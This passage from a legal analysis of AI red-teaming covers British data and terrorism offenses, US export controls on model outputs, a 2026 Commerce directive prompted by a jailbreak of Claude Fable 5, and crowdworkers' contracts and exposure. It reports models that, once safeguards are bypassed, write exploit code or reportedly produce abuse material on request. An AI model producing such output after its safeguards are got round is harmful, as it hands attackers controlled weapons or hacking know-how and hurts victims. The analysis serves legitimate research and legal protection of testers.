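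Britain has similar rules and some criminal offenses. Under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can be fined for knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the controller's consent. A provider that forbids jailbreaking could say it never consented. The tester could argue that the public interest justified her conduct. The Act also has a defense for people who reasonably believe this and are preparing academic work for publication.

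A stricter offense protects soldiers, intelligence officers and police. Section 58A of the Terrorism Act 2000 punishes anyone who "elicits or attempts to elicit" information about them that would be useful to a terrorist. Asking a model for a police officer's home address might qualify even if the model refuses. The tester could plead a reasonable excuse, but this section does not list academic research as one.

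The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and most state privacy laws apply to businesses above a certain size. The GDPR usually does not apply to an American researcher unless she works through an establishment in the EU or monitors people there.

### Testers A and C

Tester A's vaccine article adds little to his legal risk. It is protected speech in the United States, and none of the British or German offenses described here prohibits having it. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to knowingly send false information, but only if the sender intends to cause harm and has no reasonable excuse. Tester A plans to present the article as evidence of a weakness. He should remove the name of any real doctor it accuses before publishing it. Contract and hacking law remain his main concerns.

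Tester C may keep extremist texts, weapons instructions and most malicious code on her own drive in the United States, but she could get into legal trouble if she took the drive to a conference in London. The defendant in *AY* had downloaded his files in Sweden, where he could lawfully possess them, but still faced trial for having them in Britain. British border police can also examine travelers without suspicion and search their devices. Hall reports that they carried out 2,501 such examinations in Great Britain in 2024. As an academic, Tester C would have a good argument that research was her reasonable excuse, but she might have to make it after being arrested.

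She would be in a weaker position if she retrained the model to give attack instructions, since possessing the model itself could then violate section 58. The British government has also agreed to consider a new offense of creating and distributing chatbots specially trained to promote terrorism. She could avoid the existing risk by leaving the model and the saved instructions at home.

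## Export controls and secrecy laws on technical output

Export controls can make it illegal for a tester to show a model's answer to a colleague in the same office. A university that lets a student on a visa read controlled technical information can owe a civil penalty even if nobody meant any harm, whereas the criminal law on weapons instructions requires intent or knowledge. This is the main legal risk for tester D, the university team whose members share transcripts about chemical and biological weapons.

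### What the two American regimes control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover commercial and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and related articles on the U.S. Munitions List. Tester D's questions could fall under either, because the Commerce list includes many pathogens, toxins and precursor chemicals and the Munitions List includes nerve agents.

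Both regimes control information as well as objects. Under the EAR, "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. Most entries on the control list cover only "required" technology, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the features that make the item sensitive. The ITAR control "technical data", meaning information required to design, make, operate or modify a defense article, but exclude general scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach. An explanation of how nerve agents affect the body is therefore unlikely to be controlled, but the solution to a difficult production step might be.

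Chatbots can already produce information of this kind. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist who used to analyze for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one weapons category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test does not show how reliably models can do this. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a guide.

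The article argues that both definitions cover AI output because they depend on what the information is, regardless of who or what wrote it. That is a natural reading, though no court appears to have tested it. Wrong answers are harder to classify because false information isn't needed to make a weapon. A team that can't tell whether an answer is right may therefore not know whether it is controlled.

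### Releases and deemed exports

A person exports information by sending it abroad or carrying it there on a laptop. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. This includes students on visas, and JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that lawful immigration status does not remove the legal exposure.

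Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. Reading a transcript on a shared screen counts, and so does hearing a colleague explain it at a meeting. Unused access generally doesn't count, so if the student could have opened a folder but never did, its contents probably weren't released to her. The university would need access logs to show that she never opened it.

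| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality that counts | The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, and any permanent residence |
| University research | Outside the rules if the researchers are free to publish the results | Similar, but only at accredited institutions in the United States |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | About $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
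| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

The same information may need a license for one reader and not for another. In an example from Just Security, a Canadian in Canada may receive a document freely, sharing it with a South African in the United States raises a deemed-export question, and the law may forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia at all.

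### Whether a synthesized answer is already public

Both regimes exclude public information. Under the EAR, information is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, such as from an open website. The ITAR's "public domain" is narrower because it lists particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and open conferences. Information on a web page might therefore be excluded from the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

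If a model repeats a passage from a published paper, the tester can cite the paper to show that the information was already public. Her position is weaker if the model assembles an answer from scattered sources, because the combination may be new even if each piece is public. Just Security argues that such a synthesis can be new controlled information, and that sending it to one user does not publish it. Similarly, if an engineer works out a controlled process from library books, using published sources does not make her notes published.

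A tester could argue that an answer from a chatbot open to everyone is publicly available, because anyone could ask for it. A jailbreak weakens that argument, because the developer was trying to withhold the answer. Her case would be stronger if she found a public source that contains the whole answer, including how the steps fit together. Someone qualified would have to search for that source before any foreign colleague read the transcript.

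### The fundamental research exclusion

Universities rely heavily on a second exclusion, for fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises during or results from such research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it.

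The exclusion protects tester D's findings better than its raw transcripts. A table showing how often each model complied is plainly a research result. But the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone releases to researchers so they can do their work. The team would argue that the models' answers arose during its experiment, while the government could argue that the provider supplied them, as a manufacturer might lend a laboratory its blueprints.

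The team must also be free to publish. A team that chooses to leave dangerous details out of a paper can argue that it was still free to include them, but it can lose the exclusion if it signs a nondisclosure agreement that lets a developer forbid publication. Under the EAR, a review that only protects a sponsor's patents or trade secrets does not remove the exclusion. An invited tester may therefore have less protection from export law than an uninvited one, even though the invitation protects her under hacking and contract law.

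Posting everything online is not a safe way to qualify either, because the State Department said in 2015 that people need its approval before they put ITAR technical data into the public domain. Critics consider this a prior restraint on speech, and the courts have not settled the dispute.

### Exploit code and vulnerability reports

Testers who elicit hacking tools benefit from an exception that security researchers fought for. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control items connected with "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then either extract or change data or make the computer run instructions from outside. One aim was to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

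When the Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to carry out the Wassenaar agreement, researchers objected that they might need a license to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. The department set the proposal aside and negotiated changes, which the member countries adopted in 2017. The revised American rules took effect in March 2022.

Export controls on intrusion software cover the tools that generate, command or deliver it and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to get it fixed. A separate license exception allows many other exports of cybersecurity items, with stricter limits for government customers and certain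 countries.

Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a flaw in a German company's program and explains how the exploit works. The tester may send both to the company so that it can repair the program. It is less certain that she may send them to the AI provider, whose engineers may include foreign nationals, because the provider can repair its filter but not the program. She can argue that a model that writes such an exploit has a vulnerability itself, or she can avoid the question by giving the provider her prompt and leaving out the explanation.

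A prompt that only gets past a chatbot's refusals probably falls outside these controls, but one that makes an agent copy a user's files comes closer to meeting the definition.

### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

Nuclear technology falls under separate rules in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Energy Department enforces. Part 810 governs American assistance to foreign nuclear activities such as building reactors and enriching uranium. It also covers sharing such technology with a foreign national in the United States. Nationals of many countries may receive much of this technology under a general authorization, but transfers to others, including Chinese and Russian nationals, usually need specific approval. Part 810 exempts public information and the results of fundamental research, but as under the EAR, it is unclear whether those exemptions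 cover a synthesized answer. A willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further for weapons. It defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the Act's wording, it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and that person has never seen a classified file. The same reading would cover text that a model generates.

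The government relied on this doctrine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, plant tours and interviews. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government sued, arguing that it could censor even public information if someone compiled it in a way that threatened direct and irreparable harm. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and in March he blocked publication.

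The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published another amateur researcher's letter, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment.

Morland did by hand roughly what a model does when it combines scattered public facts, so United States v. Progressive is the nearest American precedent for a synthesized answer. The precedent is weak because it is a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge in a case the government abandoned. The Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions also give a tester some protection. Communicating restricted data is a crime only if she intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. That would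 be hard to show if she reported an elicited bomb design only to the provider, but not if she posted it online.

### The June 2026 directive and the status of model weights

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the Commerce Department to restrict a model itself. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time,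 so it shut both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it treated using a model over the internet as a release. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreign person worldwide.

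The older opinions help tester D less than they seem to, because they concern people who run software remotely without receiving technology. An answer that contains controlled technology is itself a transfer. The June order went further, and under its theory Anthropic would have needed a license before letting a foreign student ask Fable 5 any question.

No court has reviewed that theory. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government might well have won, since courts usually defer to agencies on export decisions, a point Cremean (2025) argues in a law review article.

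The facts behind the order were also in dispute. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. Hoefer contrasts two approaches. Officials can restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something other models do not, or they can restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The first approach would have left Fable 5 unrestricted if Anthropic's comparison was right. The second is easier to administer, but it makes almost any successful jailbreak a possible reason for a restriction, because nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive.

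On June 26, the department exempted some partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. On June 30, it lifted the whole requirement, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to the letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026).

The United States now has no specific control on model weights either. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one for the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule restricts "remote access", but BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*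 (2026) shows that the phrase refers to chips and servers. The rule targets data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, not people who prompt a chatbot.

The control on closed weights never covered Tester C's published model. Its output may still be controlled, because downloading weights lawfully does not make every answer public. She exports nothing while she reads the answers alone in the United States, but sharing a controlled answer with a foreign colleague could be an export.

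The Commerce Department appears to have issued no general guidance on model outputs. Just Security criticized the lack of guidance, and neither the letters to Anthropic nor the November rule provides any. A future letter to one company could again restrict a model without warning.

### China's draft controls

Teams that test models with Chinese partners may also have to follow China's export rules. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Since 2020 the catalogue has included some AI technologies, such as those behind personalized recommendations. In October 2026 the government proposed further controls on AI.

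An American team that only prompts a Chinese chatbot, or attacks a Chinese model whose weights are already public, needs no technology from a Chinese partner, so such controls may not affect it. A joint test could be harder if the partner wanted to install an unreleased model on a server in another country or explain unpublished methods, because either step might transfer restricted technology and need a license. A report on which prompts worked seems unlikely to count as such a transfer unless it also reveals how the developer built the model.

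### Tester D and the visiting student

Suppose one of tester D's foreign members, a graduate student, gets a model hosted in the United States to explain a controlled step in making a chemical weapon. According to Just Security, the provider is the most likely exporter because it decides who can use the model and which safeguards to install. The student is the recipient. Civil liability under both regimes is strict, so the provider cannot avoid it just by showing that the student tricked the model. The trick should still count in the provider's favor when the agency sets a penalty.

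The student and her university could still be liable, because the EAR also penalize people who cause or aid a violation, and the ITAR forbid knowingly or willfully inducing one. A jailbreak is a deliberate effort to make the provider's system release what it was withholding. But an agency would have to show that the answer was controlled and, under the ITAR, that she acted knowingly or willfully.

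The university is more clearly exposed if an American member elicits the answer and puts it in the shared folder, because the university, rather than the provider, then decides who reads it. The specialist's marks may be riskier than the transcript itself. A student may learn nothing useful from ten conflicting answers unless the specialist has marked the correct one. By marking it, the specialist shares some of her own knowledge in writing, so she could release controlled technology even if a chatbot wrote every sentence. No agency appears to have ruled on such a case.

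Whether the release needed a license depends on the information and the student's nationality. The ITAR requires authorization for almost any foreign reader, and its university exemption covers certain full-time employees but not ordinary students. The team would also struggle to apply in time, because an applicant has to describe the technology, and a red team doesn't know what a model will output until it responds.

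Prison is a risk only for willful violations. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 after he gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. University officials had warned him, which made his knowledge easier to prove. A team that ignored similar advice would be similarly exposed, while one that had never considered export law would more likely face a civil case. According to Buchalter (2026), violators can also lose their export privileges and have government contracts suspended, which a research university might fear more than a fine.

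No enforcement case over an AI model's output is publicly known. The June directive imposed a license requirement on Anthropic and did not accuse anyone of a violation.

Universities handle controlled work under technology control plans. Just Security recommends such a plan for AI companies whose foreign employees use internal models. The plan would include logs of every interaction, personnel screening, restricted access, training and audits. Tester D could adapt this plan by having only U.S. persons elicit and mark the answers to the most dangerous questions. The foreign members could design the experiment, test milder topics and analyze the scores, as long as the scores don't reveal which answers were right.

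Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Any such screening has to follow the export rules' definition of a U.S. person, which includes permanent residents and refugees. An employer that denies them a job because they aren't citizens can violate federal anti-discrimination law. If a model unexpectedly produces a controlled answer, the team should restrict access to the file and call the university's export control office before discussing the contents. Both agencies treat voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason to reduce the penalty.

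For the most sensitive subjects, developers work with the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Its staff have the clearances to judge whether an answer is correct, and they can tell a developer what to block without revealing why. A university team could ask a developer or an agency for a similar arrangement, but the agreement should state who may read the output and who will obtain any license, because permission to test a model does not include permission to share its answers with a foreign colleague.

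## The position of crowdworkers and contractors

A crowdworker who attacks a model for pay rarely deals with the model's owner. The developer hires a vendor, and the vendor recruits the workers. Each worker therefore relies on two contracts, his own with the vendor and the vendor's with the developer, which he has probably never seen. If both are sound, he has the permission that tester A lacks. If either is defective, he may be attacking the system without permission even though he is following the vendor's instructions.

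### How permission passes down the chain

Only someone who controls a computer system can permit others to use it, so permission to test a hosted model has to start with its developer. The developer authorizes a vendor to test a particular model in particular ways and to assign workers to do it. The vendor can pass that permission on to the workers but cannot expand it. If the developer agreed to attacks on its content filters and the vendor tells workers to look for other customers' data, the workers have no permission for that task.

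No court appears to have ruled on such a chain for an AI model. The best-documented failure began in 2019, when the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. According to DeMercurio and Wynn's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the written rules named them as the testers, listed the Dallas County Courthouse and allowed lockpicking at night. They carried a letter of authorization signed by court officials. After they set off the alarm on September 11, deputies read the letter, phoned one of the officials and told the men they could go. Then the sheriff arrived, said the building belonged to the county, not the state, and ordered their arrest.

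The men spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and then dropped them. In January 2026 the county settled the men's lawsuit, for $600,000 according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

That account of the night comes from the testers' own court filing. A law firm that investigated for the court system was less sure they had permission. It found the contract ambiguous about testing after business hours, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The firm was also unsure whether the state courts had authority over parts of a courthouse outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The scope may therefore have been vague, and the client may have permitted testing in areas it did not control. The settlement did not resolve either question.

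The letter was still useful as evidence that the men believed they had permission. A worker who reasonably relies on a defective permission would probably have a good defense under the American and British hacking statutes, since both require a guilty state of mind. But a defense may not prevent an arrest. A magistrate raised each man's bond from $5,000 to $50,000. She later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known the state had hired them, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

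A company whose product runs on someone else's model may not be able to authorize every attack on that product. Suppose a dating app uses an image model hosted by a larger provider, and the app's owner hires a vendor to attack the app. The owner can give permission for its own software, but the provider's usage policy may forbid bypassing the underlying model's safeguards. The vendor's worker has no agreement with the provider, so any breach of contract would probably be the app owner's. If the vendor tells the worker to open his own account with the provider, however, he accepts the provider's terms himself and may be the one who breaches them.

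HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research likewise covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, SecurityBrief UK reported. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, adopting the safe harbor does not add any system to the list that researchers may test.

### What a contract can and cannot do

| Clause | What it does for the worker | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Makes his access permitted, which removes an element of most hacking offenses | Systems the developer does not control, and tasks outside the agreed scope |
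| Waiver of claims | Stops the developer from suing him | Prosecutors and other injured parties |
| Exemption from the usage policy | Means that a jailbreak does not breach the developer's terms | Any other provider's terms |
| Indemnity | Makes someone else pay his damages and legal costs | Acts he knows are unlawful, in many cases |

The software company GitHub combines the first three in its terms for outside security researchers. It treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and promises not to pursue "civil or criminal action" or notify the police. The promise about criminal action does not bind prosecutors, who may learn of the conduct from someone else. According to HackerOne, organizations that adopt the AI safe harbor also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. Support might mean only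 a statement that the organization had authorized the research, so a worker who needs his legal bills paid should ask for an indemnity that covers them.

California's Civil Code voids an agreement to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. Many courts elsewhere reach a similar result on grounds of public policy. An indemnity can't keep a convicted worker out of prison, though it can usually still cover legal fees while guilt is in dispute.

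A contract cannot license a crime that does not depend on the owner's consent, such as receiving a sexual image of a child. A prosecutor could use a clause authorizing the crime to show that the worker knew what he would get. The people who gave the instruction could also be charged with conspiracy or aiding the offense.

### Sama's image collection for OpenAI

In February 2022 Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported from internal documents that some of the images were illegal under American law. Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document categorized some as "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Although these workers were collecting material rather than attacking a model, they received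 their instructions through the same kind of chain.

The companies gave different accounts of what went wrong. Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" about "some illegal categories" after work began. OpenAI said it never intended anyone to collect C4 images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm whether any were C4. The billing document is therefore the best public evidence of what Sama delivered, but it records how someone labeled the images, not what a court would have found in them.

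On either account, a worker who followed the later instruction had no legal protection, because OpenAI could not have authorized the collection of abuse images. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 punishes downloading or possessing such images with up to 25 years in prison. Perrigo reported no criminal charges.

Workers lower down the chain still bore the consequences of the mistake. Sama said its staff in East Africa raised concerns with executives, who stopped the pilot at once. The company dismissed people who, it said, had not vetted the request "through the proper channels". It also ended its separate text-labeling contracts with OpenAI eight months early, a decision that four employees said their managers had attributed to bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the roughly three dozen text labelers moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of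 about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. They had been taking home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and had access to individual counseling. All four workers he interviewed said that counseling was rare and unhelpful, and one said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama denied that it offered only group sessions. Even if the companies had put such promises in their contract, the workers might have been unable to enforce them, because someone who is not a party to a contract usually has to show that the parties meant to give them rights under it.

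### What xAI's workers agreed to

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI asked employees who trained its chatbot Grok to sign a waiver in spring 2025. xAI warned them in the waiver that they would encounter "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and that this might traumatize them. The company had at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By that summer, a person who worked with the image generator had been told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine.

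That September, twelve current and former workers told Business Insider that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated material about the sexual abuse of children (Tangermann, *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) reports that, according to staff, Grok had in some cases produced such material at a user's request. Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

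Tangermann adds that xAI filed no reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for 2024. That does not show xAI ignored what these workers found, because their accounts appeared in 2025 and a written story or request is not always reportable.

The waiver could make it harder for a worker to claim later that nobody had warned her, but keeping an illegal image would still be unlawful. A worker who comes across such an image needs instructions for handling it, not just a general warning about disturbing content. California law also voids contract terms that excuse a company from its own violations of law or from injuries it inflicts willfully, so xAI could not have used the waiver to escape liability for either.

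### Public contests and paid arenas

Leading AI companies supplied their own language models for a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas in August 2023 (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Participants held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and worked on 21 challenges about bias, potential harms and security flaws (Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*). Because the companies had supplied the models for this purpose, they could hardly have claimed that participants who attempted the challenges were accessing the models without authorization. Their permission would not have covered an attack on the testing platform, which another company, Scale AI, had built.

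Later contests often hide whose model the contestants are attacking. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for attacks on one anonymized model. Under the rules on Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page, contestants could be disqualified for asking the model which company it belonged to. They also had to keep successful jailbreaks secret for at least 30 days after the event. GSMA, the mobile industry association, likewise disqualifies submissions to its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* that try to identify a model's owner. Anonymity keeps a company's reputation from influencing the contest, but it prevents contestants from checking that the owner agreed to the attacks.

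The DEF CON rules incorporated Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), a contract written mainly for business customers. It protects the company much better than it protects a contestant:

- The user is responsible for her prompts and the resulting output, and must ensure that neither violates any law.
- She must cover Gray Swan's losses if a third party sues over output that infringes intellectual property, or over her negligence, willful misconduct or unauthorized use.
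- Gray Swan covers her losses if someone claims that its own service infringes American intellectual property, but not if the claim arises from a third party's product.
- Outside those indemnities, Gray Swan's liability to someone who has paid it nothing is capped at $100. Her liability has no cap.
- Third-party products accessible through the service come with their own terms.

The last clause matters if the anonymous model belongs to a company whose policy bans jailbreaking. A contestant would have strong arguments that she never accepted terms from a company whose name the organizer had hidden, and that the organizer had invited the jailbreak. The developers are also often partners in these contests. In one Gray Swan competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Several leading developers and two government institutes helped to publish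 the results, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A developer that studies attacks from a contest would look inconsistent if it sued the people who made them. Still, Gray Swan's general contest terms, as of June 2025, did not confirm that every model's owner had authorized the contest, which would have settled the matter. The safe harbor on Gray Swan's *Security* page covers people who report flaws in the company's own products, but not in third-party services.

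The same contest terms require entrants to be at least 18 and exclude people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Entrants must also confirm that no current or former job restricts what they may submit, so a crowdworker who reuses a technique from confidential work could breach both the contest terms and the contract for that work. CrowdStrike's 2026 contest, which offered $100,000, required contestants to have reached the age of majority where they live.

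Gray Swan told its DEF CON contestants not to commit illegal acts or disrupt outside systems, and to keep "all harmful suggestions" hypothetical. Its terms of service also ban unlawful, offensive or obscene activity. A court would probably find that the specific invitation to elicit harmful text overrides the general ban on offensive activity, but not the ban on unlawful activity. Keeping suggestions hypothetical also gives contestants little protection where possession is the crime, as with bomb instructions in Britain.

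### Why workers are more exposed than staff

California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they suffer by following directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. An independent contractor gets only what his contract promises. Courts determine his status by looking at how the work was actually organized, not just at the label in the contract, but he may have to sue to prove that he was an employee.

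Confidentiality clauses can discourage workers from asking for help. Gray Swan's terms of service, for example, let users share confidential information with agents who need it, which should include their lawyers, and allow disclosures that the law or a court requires. The terms have no express exception for voluntary reports to the police. Since 2016, federal law has shielded people, including contractors, from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. A company might still sue for breach of contract, though American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a crime. Few crowdworkers will know any of this. The sources in both the Sama and the xAI investigations asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or careers.

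When a worker does the job from home, his browser may save copies of images on his own computer, and his internet address may lead investigators to his home, where nothing shows that a company assigned the work. If the only copy of his instructions is on the vendor's platform and the vendor then closes his account, he may be unable to prove what the vendor told him to do.

A vendor may also send one task to workers in several countries without checking each country's law. A request for attack instructions that is lawful for a worker in Ohio could expose a worker in Leeds to a terrorism charge. Neither worker is likely to have a lawyer. The vendor's lawyers represent the vendor, whose interests conflict with the worker's once there is a question about who decided to run the prompt.

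### Employers' duties over traumatic material

Red teamers have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that research on their mental health is limited. Proposed safeguards include content warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and a choice of topics, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds more secure employment and exercises that help people step out of a role after a session.

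The legal remedy again depends on employment status. An injured employee in the United States normally claims workers' compensation, which does not require proof of fault but bars most lawsuits against the employer. States differ on whether it covers a purely psychological injury. A contractor usually can't claim workers' compensation but may sue for negligence. Workers have also sued the company that hired their employer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators, many of whom worked for its vendors, and in 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed moderators hired through Sama to sue Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya. Neither case decided what a developer owes a red teamer, but the Kenyan ruling makes it harder for a foreign company to avoid local courts by using a vendor.

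How a manager assigns the work can be unlawful. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said managers had gradually given all the testing for pornographic content to women, after men who objected were reassigned or left. In the United States, assigning unpleasant work by sex can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects employees but not independent contractors.

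A right to refuse tasks protects a worker's legal position as well as his health. If he loses pay or his account whenever he stops, he has a reason to continue even when he suspects the next image will be illegal.

### What tester B's contract should contain

Tester B deals only with the vendor, so he needs something from the developer that he can rely on himself. A signed letter would do, as would a clause in the developer's contract with the vendor that gives workers the right to enforce it. After the Iowa arrests, the state's chief justice ordered that a lawyer review all testing contracts and that the court administrator approve them personally. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. Together, the letter, contract and instructions should:

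- name the models, accounts and dates, and confirm that the owner of every model has agreed
- authorize the jailbreaks, exempt them from the usage policy and waive the developer's claims
- list forbidden content, and require a named lawyer to approve any new category in writing
- explain what to do if illegal content appears, and pay him for a task he stops or refuses
- commit the developer, and not only the vendor, to pay for his defense and any damages unless he knowingly broke the law
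- let him speak to a lawyer, the police, a regulator or a therapist
- provide a remote workspace that saves nothing on his computer, and state which countries he may work from
- give him copies to keep and a telephone number that someone answers at any hour

If a worker asks for a picture of two adults and one of the figures looks like a child, he should press a button that hides the picture and flags it by number. He should not take a screenshot or send the picture to his supervisor. Someone the vendor has designated in advance then restricts the file and reports it, following legal advice about what the company must preserve. The vendor also blocks the prompt so that no other worker repeats it. The record of the worker's prompt and his immediate report would help show that he did not knowingly obtain the picture.

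If the vendor instead asks him to run the prompt twenty more times to measure how often this happens, he should refuse, because neither the letter nor the indemnity could protect him from a charge of knowingly receiving the pictures.

The vendor might also switch the worker to a competitor's model for comparison. His letter would not cover that model unless the letter named it, and on an anonymized platform he might not notice the change. The vendor should therefore guarantee that it has permission for every model it shows him, and cover the costs if it does not.

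## How software security researchers gained legal protection

In the early 2000s, people who looked for flaws in other companies' software rarely had a contract that allowed it. They have since gained partial protection in the United States, mostly because companies and agencies published promises not to pursue researchers and the Justice Department eventually told federal prosecutors not to charge them. Apart from *Van Buren*, the courts contributed little. Six disputes between 2001 and 2022 made the problem widely known, but none ended with an appeals court deciding that security research is lawful.

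### Six disputes

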